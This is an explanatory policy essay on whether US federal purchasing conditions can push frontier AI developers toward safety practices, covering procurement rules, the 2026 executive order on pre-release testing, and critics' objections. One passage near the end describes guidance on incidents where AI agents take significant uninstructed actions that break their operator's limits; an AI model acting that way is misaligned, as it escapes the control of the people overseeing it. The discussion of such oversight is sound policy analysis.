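# Whether government purchasing power can shape AI developers' safety practices

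## How governments buy AI and what a purchase condition can require

Government procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies from private suppliers. US federal agencies now buy general-purpose AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which are among the frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable models. A purchase condition is anything a supplier must do, show or accept to win or keep a government contract. Some writers on AI policy think such conditions could spread good safety practices through the industry without a new law. These practices are the work a developer does to find and reduce harm from its models, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards, protecting the models from theft and reporting incidents. Skeptics answer that government is a small customer, that requirements get weakened during drafting,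 that a supplier can build a special version for government, and that the government may want something other than safety.

Both sides rely on procurement law. In the United States, most of it is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, which is being rewritten. Agencies began applying a simplified version in 2025 through temporary departures called deviations. In June 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding instructions to federal agencies, announced the first proposals for permanent rules. OMB (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to buy faster and with less paperwork. The basic sequence of a purchase will probably stay the same, though details may change.

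### The stages of a purchase

A competitive purchase starts with a solicitation, the document in which an agency describes what it wants and how it will choose. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.304 Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* (2026) requires the solicitation to state every factor that will affect the award and the relative importance of each. Officials have broad discretion in choosing the factors, but they must include price in nearly every case, and each factor must help the agency distinguish between competing bids.

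When an agency evaluates bids, it can treat a condition as a pass/fail minimum, which excludes any bidder that does not meet it, or as a scoring factor, which only improves the bid of a supplier that does. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.1* (2025) provides for a method called "lowest price technically acceptable," which relies almost entirely on minimums. Officials check each bid against the stated standards and take the cheapest one that passes. They do not rank the passing bids on quality, so a bidder gains nothing by exceeding the standards. In a "tradeoff" purchase, the agency weighs quality against price and may pay more for a better bid if it records its reasons. Civilian agencies must avoid the lowest-price method as far as practicable when they mainly buy information technology services, so a civilian purchase of AI services will more likely be a tradeoff, perhaps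 with a few pass/fail requirements.

A 2026 executive order illustrates the difference between making a safety practice a minimum requirement and making it a scoring factor. The order directed officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before other trusted partners get it. If an agency made participation a minimum requirement, a developer that stayed out could not win the contract, whereas if participation were a scoring factor, that developer could still win with a lower price or a better model. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the scoring factor is often more powerful at first, because suppliers adjust before a mandate is announced. She expects scoring advantages to become minimum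 requirements over time. Her argument holds only if safety is worth more points than a company can easily make up on price. A minimum requirement is hard to enforce in a market with a handful of suppliers, because the agency may have to go without the model it wants.

After the award, contract clauses keep the conditions in force for the length of the contract. A promise made during bidding has little force unless it is written into the contract. If a developer describes its safety testing in an oral presentation and both sides want that description to be binding, they must put it in writing, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not allow them to incorporate spoken statements by reference.

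A contract may also give the government an option to extend it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.2* (2026), the government's contracting officer must first find that the supplier has performed acceptably and that extending the contract is the most advantageous way to meet the need. Each option decision therefore gives the government a chance to leave, but it is less useful for adding a safety condition, because the officer must exercise the option on its existing terms. A new condition would need the supplier's consent or a new competition.

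The last stage is termination. For commercial products, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* allows the government to end a contract for its own convenience if it pays for the share of the work done and for charges directly caused by the termination. The government can also terminate for cause when the supplier is at fault. It must usually first give the supplier notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the fault is late delivery. It may then buy a replacement elsewhere and bill the original supplier for the extra cost. A buyer that cares about a safety condition would want a breach of that condition to count as cause.

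### Flow-down and false claims

Many companies that sell AI to government do not make the model they sell. A purchase condition can still reach the model's developer through a flow-down term, which the prime contractor (the firm that signs with the government) must pass on to its subcontractors and suppliers. The wording of the term determines which of them it covers. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" binds subcontractors at every tier. The General Services Administration, which runs much of civilian federal purchasing, issued a clause in September 2026 that covers only subcontractors and suppliers that handle government data.

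Prime contractors have reason to pass conditions on to their suppliers even when no clause requires it, because they are responsible for the whole delivery. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that an integrator may have to meet requirements for a model it does not control, while relying on the model's developer to report changes and security incidents. The integrator therefore writes the government's requirements into its own supply agreements, where they reach developers that never signed a federal contract. A frontier developer may not accept them, because the integrator is only one of its many customers and has less bargaining power than the government.

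The False Claims Act penalizes suppliers that falsely certify compliance with purchase conditions. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the damage the government suffered, plus a civil penalty set in the U.S. Code (2010) at $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and typically keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. They filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. For AI safety, the whistleblower provision may matter more than the penalties, because a developer's own staff know whether it ran the tests it certified, while an agency has little means of finding out.

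One case comes close to the kind of promise at issue here. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* reports that Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to resolve allegations that it sold federal agencies systems with software vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025) lists further allegations that the company failed to build security into design and development, gave too little support to the staff responsible for it, and made false statements about adhering to standards. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the legal theory behind these allegations.

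The False Claims Act has limits as a way to enforce purchase conditions. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered under the act in 2025, leaving about $1.1 billion for every other kind of fraud. A false statement must also be material, which roughly means that it bears on the government's decision to pay. An agency can strengthen its case by stating in its terms that a requirement is material, as the Energy Department did for its "unbiased AI" principles. Damages are three times the government's loss, but that loss may be hard to prove if a developer skipped a promised test and the model worked anyway.

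### Routes to a frontier model

Governments get frontier models by contracting with the developer, by buying from a cloud or software company that offers the model as part of its own service, or by hiring an integrator that builds the model into a larger system.

In 2025, the Pentagon signed direct contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI developers. These were "other transactions", a form of agreement for research, prototypes and some production that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The two sides negotiate the terms, so the government can ask for any condition, but none is included by default.

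Agencies have less room to negotiate AI terms when they buy through a software company. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, gives the example of agencies that add Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to an enterprise license they already hold. They would have to reopen the whole license to change the AI terms, and they usually do not.

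When the government buys AI through an integrator, the developer is a further step removed from the government. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, runs on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the rights and restrictions in such an arrangement may be spread across several contracts, including a commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer to which the government is not a party.

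What an agency can require depends as much on the legal form of the purchase as on the seller. Agencies buy most AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the FAR, which starts from the vendor's standard terms and limits the government's power to add requirements that are not customary in the marketplace. An agency that orders from GSA's catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, inherits the terms GSA obtained and can change little, but a condition GSA obtains once applies to many buyers. Among purchases under the FAR, those negotiated under Part 15 leave the most room to set conditions, but agencies often avoid them for AI because they are slow. The faster methods under the FAR are therefore mostly the ones in which an individual agency can require the least, and Washington Technology describes defense officials as pressing for speed and commercial terms.

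### Conditions on the system and conditions on the developer

Some purchase conditions apply only to the delivered system. For example, a contract might require the supplier to keep the agency's data separate from other customers' data and to log what the model does. The supplier can meet both requirements by configuring that agency's service, without changing anyone else's. The GSA clause consists largely of such conditions. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists separate storage of government data, an audit trail, and notice within 72 hours of security incidents that may affect that data.

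A contract might also set conditions on the developer. It could require the company to let outside experts test each new model before anyone can use it, or to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that would let a thief run a copy. These conditions govern how the company behaves towards all its customers and towards people who are not its customers. The argument about purchasing and AI safety is about conditions of this kind, because harms such as the theft of a model, or a model helping a stranger mount a cyberattack, do not depend on whether the government's own copy works properly.

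A requirement to "report incidents" is a condition on the system if it covers breaches of the agency's data, but a condition on the developer if it covers dangerous behavior by the model wherever it occurs. To tell the two kinds of condition apart, it helps to ask whether the supplier could comply by changing only what it ships to the government. If it could, the condition is on the system.

Governments already set conditions on suppliers' own conduct. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, for example, sets security standards for contractors that hold certain sensitive federal information. A rule requiring contractors to secure their model weights would be a broader use of a purchase contract, because they would be protecting their own property for the public's sake rather than the government's information.

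### The supplier's three choices

A supplier that faces a purchase condition can refuse the business, comply in a separate government product (a version with its own settings, hosting or terms, sold only to government), or comply in everything it sells. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes much the same decision for companies facing EU regulation, which first decide whether to stay in the EU market and then whether to offer one product or two. Refusing a purchase condition costs a supplier less than leaving a regulated market, because it gives up only its sales to the government and keeps every private customer in the country.

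The choice comes down to three quantities. Let V be the yearly profit from government business before the cost of the condition, C_all the yearly cost of complying everywhere, and C_sep the yearly cost of a separate compliant product. Then the supplier

- refuses if V is below both C_all and C_sep;
- otherwise builds the separate product if C_sep is lower than C_all;
- otherwise complies everywhere.

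In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $50 million a year in profit from government business, a separate government product would cost $20 million, and complying everywhere would cost $80 million. The developer builds the separate product. It would do the same if its government profit tripled to $150 million, because that profit determines only whether it complies at all. But if no separate product can satisfy the condition, as with protection for weights that every version of the model shares, the developer gives up the government business at $50 million and complies everywhere at $150 million. A condition that the supplier cannot confine to government sales therefore has effects beyond those sales, but it takes a bigger customer to impose it.

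C_all includes delayed releases and lost private sales, minus anything the developer gains if private customers value the same assurance. If the developer already follows a practice, C_all is close to zero, and the condition does little except make the practice harder to drop. V has to include everything the government could take away, which may be more than the contract being negotiated. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, for example, the administration moved to bar it from federal business generally.

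The rule leaves open whether V is large enough for frontier developers to care and whether C_all is below C_sep for the practices that matter to safety. It also assumes the condition is already in place, but someone has to write and enforce it, and it could be weakened at either stage. Tillipman notes that industry objections narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification and slowed it for years. The early-access period in the 2026 executive order shrank from 90 days to 30 before the president signed it. The outcome also depends on whether the buyer wants safety. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, which would require suppliers to give up their own limits on what the military may do with their models.

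## The case that purchasing can set safety norms without legislation

Early versions of this argument had little to do with frontier developers. In *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (2024), Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-rights group, pointed out that federal agencies were spending heavily on AI that they often could not evaluate themselves. Contracts with companies whose services relied on AI totaled more than $2 billion in fiscal 2022. The report recommended that agencies evaluate vendors' models before awarding a contract, monitor them afterwards and bring in independent auditors. It also proposed a certification for responsible AI, like the one the government uses for cloud security. Most of the proposals concerned the product an agency receives, not how the developer trains or protects models, because the main worry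 was that an agency might harm people with a biased or faulty system.

A month later, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used cybersecurity as a precedent. CSET argued that the government's cybersecurity framework had become a "de facto standard" for governments and industries around the world because so many leading companies sell to the US government. Its source was a summary of responses to a government request for information. Such responses can show that companies use the framework, but not how many adopted it because of federal contracts. CSET wanted the government to reserve costly audits for the riskiest AI systems, hire outside auditors but keep the final decision for itself, and use contracts to require suppliers to report AI incidents.

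Tillipman applied the argument to frontier models in June 2026. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up government testing of those models but disclaimed any licensing regime. She argues that purchasing can still make the testing compulsory.

### The June 2026 executive order

The order was largely a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

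The benchmark measures a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber tasks. Officials also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models meet it, after consulting other security and science officials. Under the framework, a developer can

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
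- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The order does not require a developer to fix or hold back a model that scores above the threshold. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not detect, for example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

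An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May, amid pressure from the technology industry, and told reporters he was worried about competition with China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser who had objected to the draft, welcomed the change to 30 days. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he said companies could now fit the government's review alongside their other preparations for a release, without delaying it. If he is right, taking part is only a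 small burden for developers, which makes wide participation more likely but also means the scheme changes their practices less.

The disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for the development or release of AI models. Tillipman reads this as the outcome of a fight over whether a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system. She argues that an agency does not need licensing power to decide what it buys. A company that declines the review can still release its model to the public, but the agency can refuse to buy it. The disclaimer therefore does not affect purchase conditions.

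### Three routes to a requirement

Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models. Anthropic also praised the order. Tillipman offers several reasons for companies to welcome a voluntary scheme. They would help write its terms, and joining gives them a good argument against a compulsory one. They also sell to the government and want to sell more, and they had recently seen the administration try to cut Anthropic off from federal business. Any of these motives could lead a company to participate, so OpenAI's promise is weak evidence for any one of them. Tillipman then sets out three ways the government could make participation a condition of doing business with it.

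A statute would be the most formal, clearest and most visible route. Congress could require agencies to buy frontier models only from developers that take part, much as Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires them to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. But a statute needs the legislative majority that supporters of purchasing hope to do without, and Tillipman thinks it may never come.

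The executive branch can set purchasing requirements without Congress. The president issues an order, OMB tells agencies how it applies to their purchases, and officials then write it into procurement rules or use deviations to depart from those rules. Agencies have already done this with other AI policies, including the Energy Department's "unbiased AI" clause. A national security memorandum that Trump issued in June 2026 goes further by directing defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This applies even to companies that are only subcontractors.

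The General Services Administration's September clause shows how quickly an agency can act without legislation. The agency had proposed a formal rule and taken two rounds of public comments, but then issued the clause as a deviation first. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contracting officers could use it at once, weeks before its official effective date of October 19. The clause remains policy until the agency withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule.

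The third route is informal agency practice, with no statute, regulation or standard clause. An agency buying an AI system could give bidders credit for taking part in the government's testing. A contracting officer could also consider participation when deciding whether a company is "responsible," meaning fit to do the work. Or a prime contractor could ask its model supplier to take part, to make its own bid look safer. Tillipman expects opponents to find this route the hardest to fight. A preference spread over thousands of separate purchases is harder to stop than a signing ceremony, which a few phone calls helped to block.

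Her examples show that agencies can turn a president's AI policy into contract terms without new legislation. But the examples concern other policies, so it is still a prediction that agencies will do the same with frontier-model testing.

### From federal contracts to other buyers

Tillipman expects purchase conditions to reach developers through cloud platforms, resellers and firms that use AI to deliver a service, much as they do through integrators. The conditions she has in mind include duties to report incidents, cooperate with audits, document where a system's components come from, keep government data separate and limit training on that data.

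Pre-release testing would be harder for a developer to confine to government sales than data separation, because officials examine the model before the developer's other partners receive it. If an agency required that testing as a condition of purchase, everyone who later used the model would be using one that the government had examined. However, an agency might ask only about the model it is buying, and the developer could then leave its other models out of the testing.

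Tillipman also expects agencies to treat a completed evaluation as a credential. Most lack the staff, test facilities and classified threat information to judge a frontier model's cyber abilities, and no official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a serious incident, so they will turn to a central tester. The government already has one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a General Services Administration platform on which agencies test and adopt AI. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

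Tillipman argues that being able to state that a model has been through the government's process will count in a developer's favor, even in solicitations that don't require it. She again cites Section 508 as a precedent for the spread to private buyers. Vendors documented their products' accessibility for federal agencies, and other public bodies and companies then began to ask for the same documents. The order could also spread the new label beyond the federal market, because it directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

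The credential would be of limited use to those buyers. Designation as a covered model is a warning about what the model can do, and Tillipman stresses that it is not a seal of approval. Participation shows that the government had a chance to examine the model, but not what it found or whether the developer fixed anything. Buyers can at least learn from an accessibility document how well a product meets a published standard. A bank that asked for proof of government testing would learn much less, unless the government or the developer also disclosed the results.

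### Tillipman's objection to the secrecy

Tillipman predicts that purchasing will be effective, but she does not think it is a good way to govern AI. She describes regulation by contract as opaque, negotiated vendor by vendor, and "weak at constraining what the government does with these tools." She thinks the order makes the problem worse because it puts a classified threshold at the center of what may become a condition of selling to the government.

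A company that loses business because of the threshold may have no good way to challenge it. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate," and developers gain no rights enforceable in court. A bidder could contest the published terms of a solicitation through the ordinary procedures, but these would not necessarily cover the classified benchmark behind those terms.

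She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers could otherwise prepare their models for them, but she wants the method and the meaning of the result made public. In her preferred design, CAISI would publish common standards, approved outside assessors would do much of the testing, and the NSA would contribute classified information about threats without controlling the designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related concern that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it.

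### What became of the framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1, 2026, deadline, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House would not disclose its contents. On August 4 it held a meeting for selected companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that are part of the process were to receive the details.

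Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who had heard about the meetings. According to these accounts, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. During the 30-day review, officials must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release. This timing suits companies that want to avoid delays, but it makes problems harder to fix, and the review would miss risks that arise during training or internal use.

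Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the framework was still secret in October, when Democrats in Congress pressed the White House for answers. The administration later refused to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in the case in September.

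The secrecy weakens the argument that purchasing can set norms. Developers outside the process cannot copy a practice they are not allowed to read about, and private customers cannot ask their suppliers to follow it. The large developers may still come to treat early government access as routine, but that would be a habit among a few companies rather than an industry standard.

The administration was already pressuring developers in other ways. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to remove them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the result amounts to licensing, and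 the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Tillipman was right to doubt that "voluntary" would stay voluntary. But the pressure in these two cases came from export controls and a direct request, not from a purchase condition. Developers that now submit their models may be protecting their federal sales, or they may be afraid of losing permission to release a product at all.

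Some later guidance is public, so a contracting officer could more easily copy it into a solicitation. On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They include risk assessments before a training run, independent external auditors and ways to shut an agent down quickly. These practices concern how a developer runs its own laboratory, so they are much closer to the safety practices at issue than a rule about government data is.

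### What is observed and what is predicted

Supporters of purchasing claim that it is fast, needs no legislative majority, puts scarce expertise in one place and produces standards that outlast the administration that wrote them. There is good evidence that officials can write purchasing rules quickly. They wrote the framework within 60 days, and the General Services Administration went from a June draft to a usable clause by September. Turning a policy into an enforced requirement can take much longer. Tillipman, for example, traces the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification back to a 2010 executive order.

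The claim that legislation is unnecessary is also partly established. Agencies have put AI policies into contracts without a vote in Congress, but those policies came from the president, and agencies have not yet done the same with frontier-model testing.

CAISI was a source of pooled expertise before the order, and its assessments are the best evidence that one office can test models from several developers. The order moved the key decision to the NSA. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. Axios describes the finished framework as involving various officials in the review instead of a single office. An agency that wants to rely on one trusted tester may therefore be less sure whom to ask than it was in May.

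Durability is the least certain of the four. Tillipman argues that federal risk programs outlast the administrations that create them, and she points to FedRAMP, the cloud-security program, which began as OMB guidance. But the 2024 advocates had built their proposals around President Biden's executive order on AI. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. OMB then issued new guidance under one of Trump's own orders, and a later president could do the same to the 2026 framework. FedRAMP is harder to undo because Congress eventually wrote it into law, and Tillipman wants Congress to give CAISI a firmer legal basis and more money. Purchasing may be able to start a safety standard without legislation, but on this evidence, making the standard last will probably require it.

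## The case against relying on government purchasing

Some critics of using government purchasing as a safety tool think governments can't offer frontier developers enough to change how they work. Others accept that contracts can change a company's behavior but think they are a bad way to make public rules. Many hold both views, though the two are hard to reconcile.

### A customer that companies can do without

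The industry made its version of the first argument in April 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA) was taking comments on an early draft of its AI clause. NetChoice, a free-market trade association, warned in *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* (2026) that the terms could push leading AI providers out of the federal market and leave taxpayers with worse services at higher cost. It objected that suppliers would have to reveal trade secrets in audit trails, hand over ownership of custom work and follow OMB guidance that did not yet exist. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned that the draft could in some cases eliminate the government's ability to benefit from commercial AI, as quoted in Nextgov's *Trade and industry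 groups warn of risks* (2026).

A company's threat to stop selling to the government is credible only if it would lose less by leaving than by complying. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, describes federal contracts as only a small fraction of the leading AI companies' commercial revenue and leaves open whether they would accept such terms. But trade associations have an interest in exaggerating the risk that companies will leave, and their efforts to change the draft suggest that their members would rather stay.

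States and cities have even less to offer a large developer. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed more than 600 state contracts and found a median value of about $1 million. Many local purchases also bypass the stage where an official could set conditions. Tech Policy Press describes city employees buying cheap AI tools on government purchasing cards, using free or donated ones, and receiving new AI features through existing contracts.

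Small buyers can pool their demand. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies whose standard contract clauses hold members' vendors to shared requirements, including explaining how their systems produce outputs. California is large enough to act alone. In March 2026 its governor signed an order that calls procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" for shaping markets, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026). Carnegie Endowment gives the state's budget as $310.8 billion, but California's leverage over an AI company comes only from the part it might spend on AI.

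Advocates have a better reply at the federal level. In Tillipman's account, the US government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls entry to federal business, a combination no ordinary customer has. She observes that contractors lobby, protest and sue over terms but rarely stop selling to the government. If so, a developer will accept more demanding terms than its current federal revenue would justify. But some of that extra pressure comes from powers other than purchasing. A company that complies because it fears export controls or a supply-chain-risk designation (a legal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government contracts) is responding to the state's power to punish it. A city or a foreign government that copied the contract terms would not have that power.

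### Separate products and softened requirements

Even a developer that wants government business may comply only in the version it sells to the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* warns that the draft clause would force "federal-only product forks," shrink the pool of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices. The paper focuses on the quality of what agencies could buy, but a fork would also keep any safety improvements from reaching other customers.

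This objection holds only where a separate product is possible and cheaper, so it is weak against a condition such as protecting shared model weights. Advocates can point to Section 508, the accessibility law. According to Tillipman, vendors subject to it found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to maintain two product lines. The Foundation for American Innovation itself notes that the government has been moving FedRAMP, its cloud-security program, away from federal-only offerings after years of delay and paperwork. That experience suggests that separate versions are feasible but leave government buyers with slower access and fewer options.

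Suppliers can also get a requirement weakened before it takes effect. The foundation cites OMB's rules on secure software, which required suppliers to attest to their own development practices. Officials narrowed those rules, extended the deadlines and finally rescinded them, leaving agencies to choose their own checks according to risk. The foundation thinks this corrected a mistake, but someone who wanted those practices to become standard could fairly ask why conditions on frontier models would do better.

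However, groups outside industry also comment on drafts, and removing a term can make a clause safer. Digital-rights groups objected to GSA's draft, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reports that a later version dropped the requirement to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes" and added safeguards for data and privacy. The claim that drafting weakens requirements therefore has to be limited to costly safety conditions, and the GSA clause contained few of those to begin with.

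### What a public buyer can specify and check

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can regulate AI, even if suppliers want their business. He wrote *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail* in response to British advocates such as the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which had described procurement as a form of "soft regulation." His fullest argument, in *Procurement tools for AI regulation by contract*, follows a purchase from start to finish.

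A government buyer starts out knowing less than the sellers. It can consult them before writing the requirements, but technology companies guard their methods, and those that respond can steer the requirements toward their own products. Strict minimum standards are also risky, because if no bidder meets them, the buyer has to start again.

A buyer needs measurable criteria to compare bids. Sanchez-Graells uses explainability as an example. A buyer that wants an "explainable" system has to decide whether the system must explain each output or only how it works in general, and what an explanation must contain. Experts dispute most of the available methods. Under EU law, the buyer must also consider other ways of meeting the same requirement, so it cannot simply prescribe one.

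The buyer could instead write the requirement into the contract as a duty to perform later. But under EU case law, it cannot assess compliance with such duties when it awards the contract. It can only ask bidders to promise compliance, which creates what Sanchez-Graells calls the risk of "awarding the contract to the best liar." If the winner breaks the promise, the buyer may only be able to claim money, and it may depend too heavily on the system to end the contract quickly.

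Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, calls the British policy of leaving AI to public buyers a "regulatory hallucination," meaning a plausible but confidently wrong answer. He concludes that a buyer in this position will either fail to regulate or borrow its standards from industry, and so end up following rules that its suppliers wrote. In a Jotwell review of the article, the legal scholar Orla Lynskey adds that a purchasing office normally acts on behalf of the department that wants the system, so it is unrealistic to expect the office to restrain that department as well.

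Giulia Cusenza studied published US state contracts for AI and found that they often failed to address AI's particular risks, according to the abstract posted by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025). She blames weak bargaining power, poor information and too much reliance on generic templates. Her remedies include legislation, collective purchasing and standard AI contracts, so she thinks buyers could do better with help.

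Sanchez-Graells is mainly concerned with how public bodies use AI, and he bases his analysis on EU law, though he expects the practical lessons to apply elsewhere. His argument defeats purchase conditions on frontier developers only if their safety practices are as hard to specify as "trustworthy AI." Some are, such as having adequate safeguards. But an official can establish fairly easily whether outside testers had access to a model for 30 days before its release, though the quality of their testing is harder to judge. Sanchez-Graells also calls cybersecurity a relatively straightforward subject for contract duties.

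The Open Contracting Partnership (2024) explains why that judgment is difficult. The hazards of an AI system depend on how it is used, whereas a laboratory can establish whether a paint is safe for toys without knowing which toys it will cover. Tests for dangerous capabilities partly avoid this problem because they measure what a model could help anyone do.

The advocates' best reply is that agencies could leave the technical judgment to a specialist body and require its test. One such body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Sanchez-Graells accepts that purchasing could build on requirements from an independent regulator. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a summary of his recommendations, proposes a British authority that would certify industry standards, write its own where none were suitable and license public-sector uses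 of AI in advance. CAISI has none of those powers and is not independent of the government. Creating an authority with those powers would require legislation, which purchasing was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Rules made one contract at a time

Tillipman has less doubt that contracts can change companies' behavior, but she argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that they are a poor substitute for public law. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and they can change it without consulting anyone else. In early March 2026, for example, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced amendments to its days-old Pentagon agreement in a social media post. The full text was not public, so outsiders could not tell how the new limits on surveillance would work.

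Enforcement also comes late, after a forbidden use has already happened. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. The Pentagon's "other transactions" don't include that procedure unless the parties negotiate it. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) adds that the government can avoid a supplier's restrictions by switching suppliers. He concludes that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president.

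Most of this criticism concerns contracts that a company uses to restrain the government. A safety condition on a purchase restrains the company instead, and the government is better placed to enforce it because it can withhold payment or decline to renew. Some conditions are also open to public comment. GSA, for example, published a draft of its AI clause, took comments and revised it. The objection holds for conditions that officials negotiate in private or base on a secret standard, such as the classified benchmark for frontier models. It also has force against any condition that lapses with the contract, unless the developer has by then found its own reasons to continue the practice.

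### The goals of the buyer

An effective purchasing system advances whatever goals the current administration has. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised this problem in April 2026. It calls procurement a "time-honored and often appropriate" way to pursue policy, and thinks governments should favor suppliers that support open-source software or the right to repair and withhold money from contractors with inadequate security. But it argued that GSA's draft would make AI less safe, because a company would have to disable any guardrail it had adopted under its own policies that stopped a model from answering a government request.

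In formal comments, EFF (2026) and three other groups called the likely result "the worst of both worlds," because vendors that stayed would remove safeguards and responsible companies might stop selling to the government. One of those groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology, had proposed in 2024 that federal purchasing be used to promote responsible AI. The groups therefore object to what this administration was asking for, and they might well support a safety condition written by a different administration.

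Rozenshtein considers the same problem with the politics reversed, imagining a president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be free to do so. Anyone who wants the government to have strong purchasing power has to accept that their political opponents will have it too when they take office.

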